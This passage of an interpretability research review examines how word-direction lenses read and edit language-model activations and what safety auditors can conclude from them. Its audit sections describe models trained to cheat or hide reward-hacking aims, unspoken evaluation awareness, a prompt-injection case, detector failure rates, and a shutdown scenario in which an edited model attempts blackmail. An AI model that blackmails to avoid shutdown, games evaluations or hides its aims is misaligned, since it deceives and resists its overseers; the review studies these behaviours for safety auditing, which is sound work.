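| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the readings at similar rates in all four tasks. Across the eight passages, when the model named the language or answered questions about it, its answers matched the swapped-in language on essentially every trial. Its output on the other two tasks hardly changed. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the reading while the model continued the text could correctly infer the passage's language, but would be wrong to conclude that the continuation depended on the direction for that word.

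The model needs information about the language to write fluent Spanish. It must get this information from something the swap did not change, such as other directions or the tokens of the passage, since the swap edited only the question. The experiment therefore shows that the "Spanish" direction at the question tokens matters for only some tasks, not that the model continues a text without using information about its language.

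*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* repeated many of these experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers, and got different readings. The language's name was always in the lens's top five when the task explicitly called for it, and never when the model only had to process the text. The rerun therefore provides no second example of a language name that the lens can read but the model doesn't use.

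### A count that the lens does not show

The opposite mismatch appeared in a test of line length. The researchers gave Sonnet eleven passages broken into lines of similar width. To continue one well, the model has to track how many characters it has written and start a new line at the right point. It did so on nearly every passage, but the lens showed almost no numbers anywhere in the prompt.

When the researchers asked the model how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens's output. In one example, numbers were in the lens's top three at twenty positions, and the model answered "46". Replacing every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When the researchers instead asked which letter the count starts with, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to write one. The same swap changed that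 answer from "F" (for "forty") to "S" (for "sixty").

The swap did not affect where the model broke lines, but this is weak evidence because a swap does almost nothing when neither word is present in the activation. The model's correct line breaks are better evidence, because placing them requires some measure of length. Judging by the lens alone, the model would have seemed not to have counted.

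*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) found a similar difference between having information and having it in a readable form. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B a passage and a table that matched four languages with letters. One question asked for the letter matched with the passage's language. Another asked whether the passage contained a question mark, which the model can answer without identifying the language. The model got 94% right on both, but the Jacobian lens ranked the language an average of 8.9 percentile points higher when the question required it.

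Needing the language to answer a question made it more readable as a word, but a linear probe could recover it from the activations even when the question did not call for it. With a single set of weights for all the questions, the probe was right 57.5% of the time for the question about question marks and 80.8% when the model had to name the language. The same procedure reached only 9% with shuffled labels.

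### Changing an intermediate step

The most striking results came from swapping intermediate steps that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" concept with "ant" changes the answer to "6".

The researchers tested 50 two-step questions of this kind. They replaced each intermediate with a random one from the same category and counted a success only if the model's top answer was correct for the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using logit lens or tuned lens directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models. The rerun on Qwen succeeded in 52% of 90 trials, which is fairly high given that the model answered only 63% of the unedited questions correctly.

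Other examples suggest that the swap does more than put a word into the output. In one, Sonnet completed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". A "light" direction that only made the model say "light" would not promote "morning".

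In another prompt, the model had to choose between A and B after learning that its previous choice, A, had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these two strategies reversed the choice in both cases, although the model output only one letter.

When the model was given a Chinese prompt for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping their directions for those of "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The English word directions therefore affected the Chinese answer, which is consistent with either using English as an intermediate step or using a concept shared by both languages.

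Some swaps probably fail because the lens only has directions for single tokens. The model correctly gives "Russian" as the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, but the lens has no direction for "Tchaikovsky", only for pieces such as "tch". Swapping that piece for "beeth" does not change the answer. With the template lens, which has directions for whole words, swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changes the answer to "German".

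### Does the intermediate's direction already contain the answer?

A swap could succeed because the directions overlap, for instance if the "spider" direction contained some of the "8" direction and the "ant" direction some of the "6" direction. More subtly, the model in the champagne example might combine a general concept of Frenchness with "capital city" to get "Paris", without identifying France as a separate step. Swapping "France" for "China" would still work, because it would replace Frenchness with Chineseness.

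In the answer-swap control, swapping the intermediate concept (the country) took effect earlier in Sonnet than swapping the answer. Both explanations predict instead that swapping "Paris" for "Beijing" would work at least as early in the network as swapping the countries. The result is good evidence for a real intermediate step in typical successful trials, though the comparison relies on a median and so can't rule out overlap on some prompts.

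An arithmetic prompt showed the order of the steps more directly. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens's readings, 21 first ranked highest at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. In activation patching experiments, each value affected the answer at the same depths where it appeared in the readings, so the order held for the values' causal effects as well.

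### How much of the effect passes through word directions?

The lens might find only one of several directions that represent an intermediate, while most of the model's computation relies on the others. To test this, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds a direction for each intermediate without using the lens. The direction for "China" is the average activation over prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different questions about it, minus the average over all intermediates.

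They split the resulting direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part approximates the original direction by combining 25 of the lens's word directions with non-negative weights, and it accounts for only about 10–15% of the original's variance. They then swapped intermediates on 90 two-step prompts, using the J-space part, the remainder, or the word directions alone.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials that gave the new intermediate's answer |
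|---|---|
| The two words' Jacobian lens directions | 60% |
| The J-space part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with J-space amounts held at their original values | 6% |

The small J-space part was as effective as the word directions, and more than twice as effective as the much larger remainder. In the last row, the researchers prevented later layers from changing the amounts of the relevant word directions, which eliminated 22 of the remainder's 28 percentage points. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to come from later layers converting it into those word directions.

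The 6% may understate what the remainder can do by itself, because holding the word directions at their original values preserves a strong signal for the old intermediate, which the remainder has to overcome. The test shows that the remainder rarely changes the answer against that signal, but the model might still answer less well without the remainder.

The researchers found an even larger difference when they asked Sonnet to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the word directions put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. Swapping the J-space part did so in 59%, and swapping the remainder did so in 5%, which fell to zero when the researchers held the word directions fixed. This result is less surprising than the one for two-step questions, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on the model's output.

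Mazaheri found that a single lens direction played a more modest role in Qwen. The test copied activations from the end of one question about a passage's language into another question with a different passage and table. If the patch succeeds, the model looks up the first passage's language in the second prompt's table and answers with the matching letter. That letter does not appear in the first prompt, so the model can't copy it from there.

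Removing the language's lens direction from the patched activation reduced the rate of such answers by 19–46%, depending on the layer and on how the prompts were paired. Removing an equally large amount of a random direction had almost no effect, and neither, on average, did removing the directions of other languages. The language directions overlap heavily, with an average cosine of 0.50, but the rate still fell when Mazaheri removed only the part of the correct direction that was perpendicular to the 19 others. The direction therefore carried some of the patch's effect, but at least half remained without it. This doesn't contradict the result for Sonnet, where the researchers held a whole set of related word directions fixed.

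### One swap, many questions

If a word direction represents a concept that many parts of the model can use, the same swap should work whatever the question. In global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain, this general availability is called broadcast. When the "France" direction was swapped for the "China" direction on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the model gave the correct answer for China each time.

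The full test had 16 kinds of question, four each about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling its strength raised this to 101, or 53%. At normal strength, the swap worked about as often in Qwen, in 80 of 192 trials.

Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Swaps with months succeeded some of the time, and swaps with animals rarely did. In most failures, the original answer stayed in first place, but the intended answer often appeared further down the list.

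Swaps failed mainly when the original word's direction was weak in the unedited activation, which follows partly from the swap formula. For numbers, the model may calculate without using word directions, or it may represent small numbers along directions that the lens does not find. The test gives strong evidence of broadcast for countries, but doesn't establish it for every concept the lens can read.

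### Removing words

The researchers also removed word directions to test whether the model needed them. In one experiment, they used 63 descriptions, such as one of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked Sonnet either to name the country described or to name a different country.

Removing the "France" direction from layers at 75–92% of the model's depth made the model less likely to say "France", whether it had to name France or a different country. Removing it at 38–54% hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake when it had to name a different country. Removing another country's direction by the same amount had a much smaller effect. The "France" direction in the earlier layers therefore seems to help the model avoid saying "France", even though the model can say it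 without that direction. A test that only asked the model to name France would not have shown this effect.

The researchers then ablated many words at once by removing the ten strongest Jacobian lens directions at every position in a band of layers. They kept the directions for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they would not simply block the output. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the ablation changed the model's predictions much less.

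The ablation was also tested on fourteen tasks. Even with the widest band, scores stayed near normal for multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage. The ablated Sonnet scored well below the unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on translation, summarisation, analogies and writing sonnets. The ablation affected performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its reasoning, perhaps because the written steps replaced some of the information it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

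The rerun on Qwen found a milder effect on questions the model had originally answered correctly. Removing the ten directions that best reconstructed each activation left 64% of the answers correct, compared with 97% after removing the directions of ten random words.

An activation's strongest directions usually account for more of it than random directions do, so the larger effect in these comparisons could come from the amount removed rather than from the concepts. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran a stricter control on Mamba-2, a model that carries information between tokens in a continually updated state instead of using attention. Removing ten lens directions from its residual stream left 22 of 37 correct answers intact. Removing individual coordinates with a similar amount of variance left 22 or 26 intact, depending on which coordinates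 they chose. In that model, removing the lens directions was no more damaging than removing a comparable amount of unrelated activity.

Sonnet's results are harder to explain as general damage, because its performance on several tasks held up even under the widest ablation. But general damage may affect tasks with short or fixed answers less than translation or poetry. The targeted swaps are therefore better evidence for the role of particular concepts, and the broad ablation suggests which kinds of task depend on them.

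### When the model rebuilds what an edit removes

Experiments on looped models show that editing a concept in only one loop can understate how much the model uses it. Ouro, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, runs its 48 layers four times for each prediction. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that the broadcast swap succeeded in 38% of trials when maintained through loops two to four, but in only 21% when applied in the second loop alone.

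A swap in the second loop alone could fail because later loops partly restored the original answer. In the failed trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of the second loop but fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, when the original answer ranked first again.

A model may still use a concept even if ablating it does not change the model's answers. Removing one concept's direction in the second loop left all 42 correct answers unchanged, but removing ten directions in the same loop left only 6 correct. The later loops could apparently rebuild one missing direction but not ten.

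Huginn, another looped model, repeats a group of four layers and receives the encoded prompt again on each pass. The broadcast swap worked in 13% of its trials. However, the unedited model answered only 44% of the questions correctly, so some swaps may have failed because the model lacked the necessary knowledge rather than because of how it represents concepts.

The results from Mamba models are also hard to interpret because the models lacked much of the knowledge the questions required. Wang and Reid swapped coordinates in both the residual stream and the recurrent state, which is the information a Mamba layer carries from one token to the next. In each of three models, the swaps gave the intended answer to two-step questions in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials, but the unedited models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 correctly. Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary transformer of similar size, did no better,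 with 5 successful swaps and 19 correct answers before editing. The low success rates are therefore not good evidence that Mamba models in particular lack usable intermediate concepts.

On all six sets of test prompts, the Jacobian lens recovered intermediates more reliably from Mamba-2's recurrent state than from its residual stream, but this did not guarantee that edits to the state would be more effective. An edit that transferred one word's component in the state to another word gave the intended two-step answer in only one of 90 trials, the same rate as edits along random directions.

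Wang and Reid also tried a stronger edit that always pushes the activation towards the intended word. A coordinate swap can push it away from that word if the activation already contains more of it than of the word being replaced. In Mamba-2, the stronger edit raised the number of trials in which a chosen category member entered the top five outputs from 114 to 333 out of 335.

The improvement did not carry over to two-step questions, where the models often just output the new word. For example, after a change from Einstein to Newton, a model might answer a question about the scientist's first name with "Newton" instead of "Isaac". In one Mamba-3 model, the stronger edit produced the intended answer in 16 of 90 trials when applied to the recurrent state alone, and in none when the residual stream was also edited. Making a model more likely to output the word for a concept can therefore interfere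 with its use of that concept.

One result from Claude did not carry over to Qwen. The researchers told Sonnet that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations on the user's message. In most trials, Sonnet named the word when asked what it had detected, without saying it earlier in its reply. Qwen never gave the inserted word as its top answer in 101 attempts, although swapping intermediates worked well in the same model. Ouro succeeded 31% of the time despite being about a tenth of Qwen's size, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference.

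### Equal changes in the reading, unequal changes in the answer

How much a component changes the lens's reading may not be a good measure of its importance. Mazaheri separately patched the residual stream, the attention module's output and one attention head's output at layer 39 of Qwen, using activations from a prompt about another language. Each patch moved the other language up the lens's ranking by a similar factor, between about 43 and 68 on average.

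The three patches had very different effects on the answer. Patching the residual stream made the model choose the letter for the new language in 29 of 80 pairs of prompts. Patching the attention module did so in one pair, and patching the single head in none. The residual stream patch also raised that letter's logit, relative to the incorrect alternatives, 7.4 times as much as the weakest patch did.

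The smaller patches did raise the letter's score slightly, but across individual trials, the change in the reading correlated only weakly with the change in the answer, at 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08 for the three patches. Mazaheri concludes that the lens's reading is uncalibrated as a measure of use, because two components can make a word equally visible while one has several times the effect on what the model does.

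## What can a safety auditor conclude from a projection?

An auditor can use a projection to detect bad behaviour, explain it or fix it. Detection only requires a projected word that reliably accompanies the behaviour, whether or not the model uses the information the word represents. An explanation requires evidence that the model uses that information to produce the behaviour. A fix requires an intervention that changes the behaviour without damaging anything else.

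| Purpose | What the auditor needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A correlation that holds on new cases | Measure it on held-out prompts and models at a tolerable false-alarm rate, and compare it with a reader that sees only the transcript |
| Explanation | Evidence that the model uses the information | Remove or swap the word's direction, with a related word as a control |
| Fix | An intervention that works | Try it on held-out cases, check ordinary tasks for damage, and compare it with simpler changes such as a new prompt |

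### Detection at a realistic threshold

A detector can rank cases almost perfectly and still miss most of them when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe tested for detecting falsification in transcripts of AI agents. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe detected 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification. At 1%, it detected 18.9%. If 20 transcripts in 10,000 contained falsification and the same rates applied to whole transcripts, the probe would detect about 11 of the 20 at the 2% threshold and raise about 200 false alarms.

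The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the Gemini transcripts. The probe therefore had no information about Gemini beyond the text. A high score for an activation-based detector doesn't show that looking inside the audited model helped, so the comparison with a transcript reader matters.

A correlation that holds on one task can also fail to hold on another. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a collusion score that averages the similarity between the agents' activations over all six pairs of agents. The score also rises when the task itself leads all the agents to agree, and a single colluding pair changes only one of the six similarities.

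### Recovering a secret word

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) compares the logit lens with a transcript reader. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Each copy had its own word, which did not appear in the training data or the prompts. To recover the word, they applied the lens at layer 32 throughout a response, averaged each token's probability over positions, and discarded tokens the model had written.

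| Method | Words found in at least one of ten responses | Success rate over all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Another model that reads the hints, one guess | 95% | 54.5% |

The lens recovered information that the models never revealed when asked directly. But another model guessing from the hints did better with one guess than the lens did with five. Cywiński and colleagues expect hint-reading to work less well on a model that actively conceals an objective. That is plausible, but the lens might also do worse on such a model. The team chose layer 32 because secret words often surfaced there, which may overstate the lens's accuracy if they chose the layer using the same models they tested.

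A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added models that hide an encoded instruction or their knowledge of the user's gender. The logit lens consistently helped an auditing model guess the secret, but it helped less than starting the audited model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and letting it finish the sentence. This second method requires no access to activations.

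### Models trained to misbehave

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the Jacobian lens to two models that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its training began with documents describing ways to cheat, continued with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and ended with safety training. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the researchers made the reply start with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" among the lens's top ten. They found many such words in the cheating model and almost none in a comparison model without this training.

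The words were already common after the model had trained on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning rewarded any cheating. They became more common with reinforcement learning and less common with safety training, but their presence alone doesn't show whether a model has learned to cheat or has only learned about cheating.

One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the Jacobian lens's top 25 even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" The Jacobian lens showed neither word on any prompt in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither in the model with the hidden aim. The Jacobian lens is therefore promising for screening models, but it can't identify which answers the hidden aim affected, because the words also appear where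 the aim is irrelevant.

Narrow training may make secret-keeping models unusually easy to interpret. Cywiński and colleagues warn that small, specialised datasets can leave artificial traces in activations, so they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat when training two of their three kinds of secret-keeping model. An auditor would need to test a projection on a model trained with a similar precaution, or on one that acquired its behaviour in some other way, before expecting the same success on an ordinary model.

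### Predicting unspoken evaluation awareness

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test overstates its safety. Auditors usually look for statements such as "this is a test" in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing such a statement.

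*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* turns the lens into a score for this:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words.

On Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose when researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also fell on all eleven sets of evaluation prompts when they rewrote the prompts to look more like real use, although the drop was statistically significant on only eight. The score's AUROC was 0.853 against labels from a natural-language autoencoder, a system that translates activations into sentences. Because those labels are also derived from activations, this figure measures agreement between the two methods.

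Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, obtained a label from the model's behaviour instead. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, and to mention neither the symbol nor the suspicion in its reasoning. The symbol responds to what the model believes about its situation. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, but in only 0.1% when the system prompt said the model was not being evaluated.

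They then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason. They tested 22 scores based on the Jacobian lens, including Anthropic's. The best one compared words about evaluation with words about deployment.

| Prompts | AUROC of Anthropic's score | AUROC of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real user conversations | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.542 | 0.777 |
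| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Anthropic's score was close to chance on three of the four sets. Even 0.717 is probably optimistic, because it belongs to the best of 22 scores, chosen on the same prompts used to measure it. On BBH, a much simpler rule, checking whether the prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, higher than any of these scores. The best linear probe had a median of 0.661, and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, had a median of 0.632. Both were lower than the median of the best lens score.

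The label is also incomplete. The symbol appears mostly in response to quiz-like formats, and in only 5% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. The original Qwen model sometimes expressed suspicion about the intent behind such requests. If the trained model still has this suspicion but omits the symbol, a lens that detects it will be scored as wrong. The model may also recognise a test only while reasoning, after the lens has read its activations. The results show that the lens is not yet a reliable detector of unspoken evaluation awareness in this model, but they don't show that the readings on Claude were wrong.

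### When two readings agree

Two readings of the same activation can agree on information that the model doesn't use. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate when nine models settle on an answer during written reasoning. They counted a model as committed once the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. On only 61.9% of steps, this measure matched whether the answer had already appeared in the text. Often the lens showed the answer while the model was still writing what looked like deliberation.

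The lens was checked against Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into another prompt so that the model can describe it. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps in the middle of the network and 74.7% at the final layer. The tuned lens and the logit lens agreed on at least 99.2% of steps in each of the four settings compared. This agreement makes it less likely that the reading is an artifact of one method. But in the three-number model of Rome and Paris, many decoders could read the answer correctly from the second coordinate, even though changing that coordinate has no effect on the output.

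Li and colleagues accept that the lens is correlational and add an ablation of the answer token's unembedding direction. They multiply the amount they subtract by 1, which removes the direction, or by 3, 5 or 10, which reverses it and makes it two to nine times as large. They report the strongest effect across these settings and acknowledge that it may overstate the effect of a single setting. By this measure, up to 23% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers changed between correct and incorrect, as did up to 38% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 55% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The last figure comes from 20 questions.

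These changes show that the direction can affect the answer. But the direction also directly raises the score of the answer's token, so reversing it late in the network may simply stop the model from writing that token. Another experiment tests more directly whether the later reasoning matters. Replacing the text of steps written after the lens had stabilised changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This is evidence that the model did not need those steps, and it comes from changing the text, not from the agreement between lenses.

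### What removing "fake" can explain

Most of the audits in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggest explanations without testing them. In one, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received invented results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at those results, which suggests that the model took them for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it). An auditor might not have thought of this explanation from the reply alone.

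A suggestive word can also have a harmless explanation. In another audit, Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong answer. The lens showed "hiding" when the model called the tool, before the wrong answer came back. The paper attributes the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

The researchers did test one explanation with an intervention. They placed Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. Early in the prompt, it also showed "fake" and "fictional". To find out whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions of 28 tokens like these at every position in the middle layers and ran six versions of the scenario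 30 times each.

| | Unedited model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Neel Nanda, a co-author of several of the patching studies described earlier, objects that the edit may affect the model's behavior through the text it writes. Removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake", and if it has not written that it is being tested, it continues from different reasoning. The model could then attempt blackmail because that sentence is missing, rather than because it no longer silently recognizes the test. Nanda still expects some direct effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it did not mention a test.

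The unedited model did not mention a test in about 52 of its 180 runs, which allows a rough check of the objection. If the missing sentence were the whole explanation, blackmail should occur in about 7% of those runs, as it did in the edited runs, and the chance of seeing none in 52 would be about 2%. This favours a direct effect, but only moderately, because the 52 runs are not a random sample. The model may have skipped the sentence when it had already rejected blackmail on ethical grounds. A better test would give the edited and unedited models the same reasoning text and compare what they do next.

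The objection matters less if the auditor only wants to know whether Sonnet would ever attempt blackmail when it doesn't treat the scenario as a test. The edit exposed such a tendency whether or not it worked through the text, unless it simply impaired the model's judgement. Removing 28 unrelated tokens would help to rule out such impairment. The edited model still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs, often on the grounds that it is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

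### Turning a reading into a fix

A direction that fails as a detector can still change behaviour. One probe that Donnelly and colleagues tested was the difference between activations on prompts describing an evaluation and prompts describing real use. Its median AUROC was 0.485, no better than guessing. Yet steering along the same direction towards real use reduced the share of WildChat answers containing the § symbol from 14.8% to 0.9%. On MMLU, the share fell only from 99.7% to 90.6%. A system prompt saying that the model was not under evaluation reduced both shares to 0.2% or less, so an auditor who wanted this change would do better to edit the prompt.

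*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes a training-based fix. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles relevant to the task. They never asked for a reflection during testing. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

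After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens's readings. Removing the directions of 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on those directions. On a second test, with roles that had hidden instructions to deceive, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 word directions raised the trained model's score only to 0.23 and also raised the original model's to 0.48, so the ethical words explain less of the improvement on this test.

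### What an absent word means

The paper does not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient for safety. Well-practised misbehaviour might become automatic and bypass the J-space, much as Sonnet broke lines at the right length while the lens showed almost no numbers. The key concept in a plan might also have no single-token name.

Other methods of reading activations sometimes reveal what a lens misses. In nearly all cases where Patchscopes and the logit lens gave different results on whether a model had settled on an answer, only Patchscopes showed that it had. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide a secret word, then applied the logit lens to the average difference between each copy's activations and the original model's. The secret word ranked highly when a cooperative copy was giving hints. In some settings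 where the copy refused to answer or discussed something else, the word ranked about as low as it would by chance.

Linear probes identified the secret word almost perfectly in all these settings, but this doesn't prove that the word was present. The training and test examples came from the same copies, so a probe could succeed by identifying the copy rather than the word. In such a case, the auditor needs to test the probe on held-out models as well as held-out prompts.

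A word's absence from a lens reading is more informative if the same lens shows the word when the model is known to hold the relevant belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts words about falsity in Jacobian lens readings. These words were common when the original model processed a false statement, and they also appeared when a model trained to believe certain false facts encountered a different false fact. A third model, trained to accept facts stated in a marked part of its prompt, showed no more of these words for false facts than for true ones. The first two results make the third more informative, but the third model could still represent disbelief in a form that the lens does not show.

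The more often a warning word appears in runs with misbehaviour, the more its absence should reassure an auditor. Suppose 20% of runs involve misbehaviour, and the word appears in 57% of those runs and 2% of the others. If the word is absent, the probability of misbehaviour falls from 20% to about 10%. If the word instead appears in only 19% of the bad runs and 1% of the others, its absence lowers the probability only to 17%. An auditor cannot measure these rates for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet observed.
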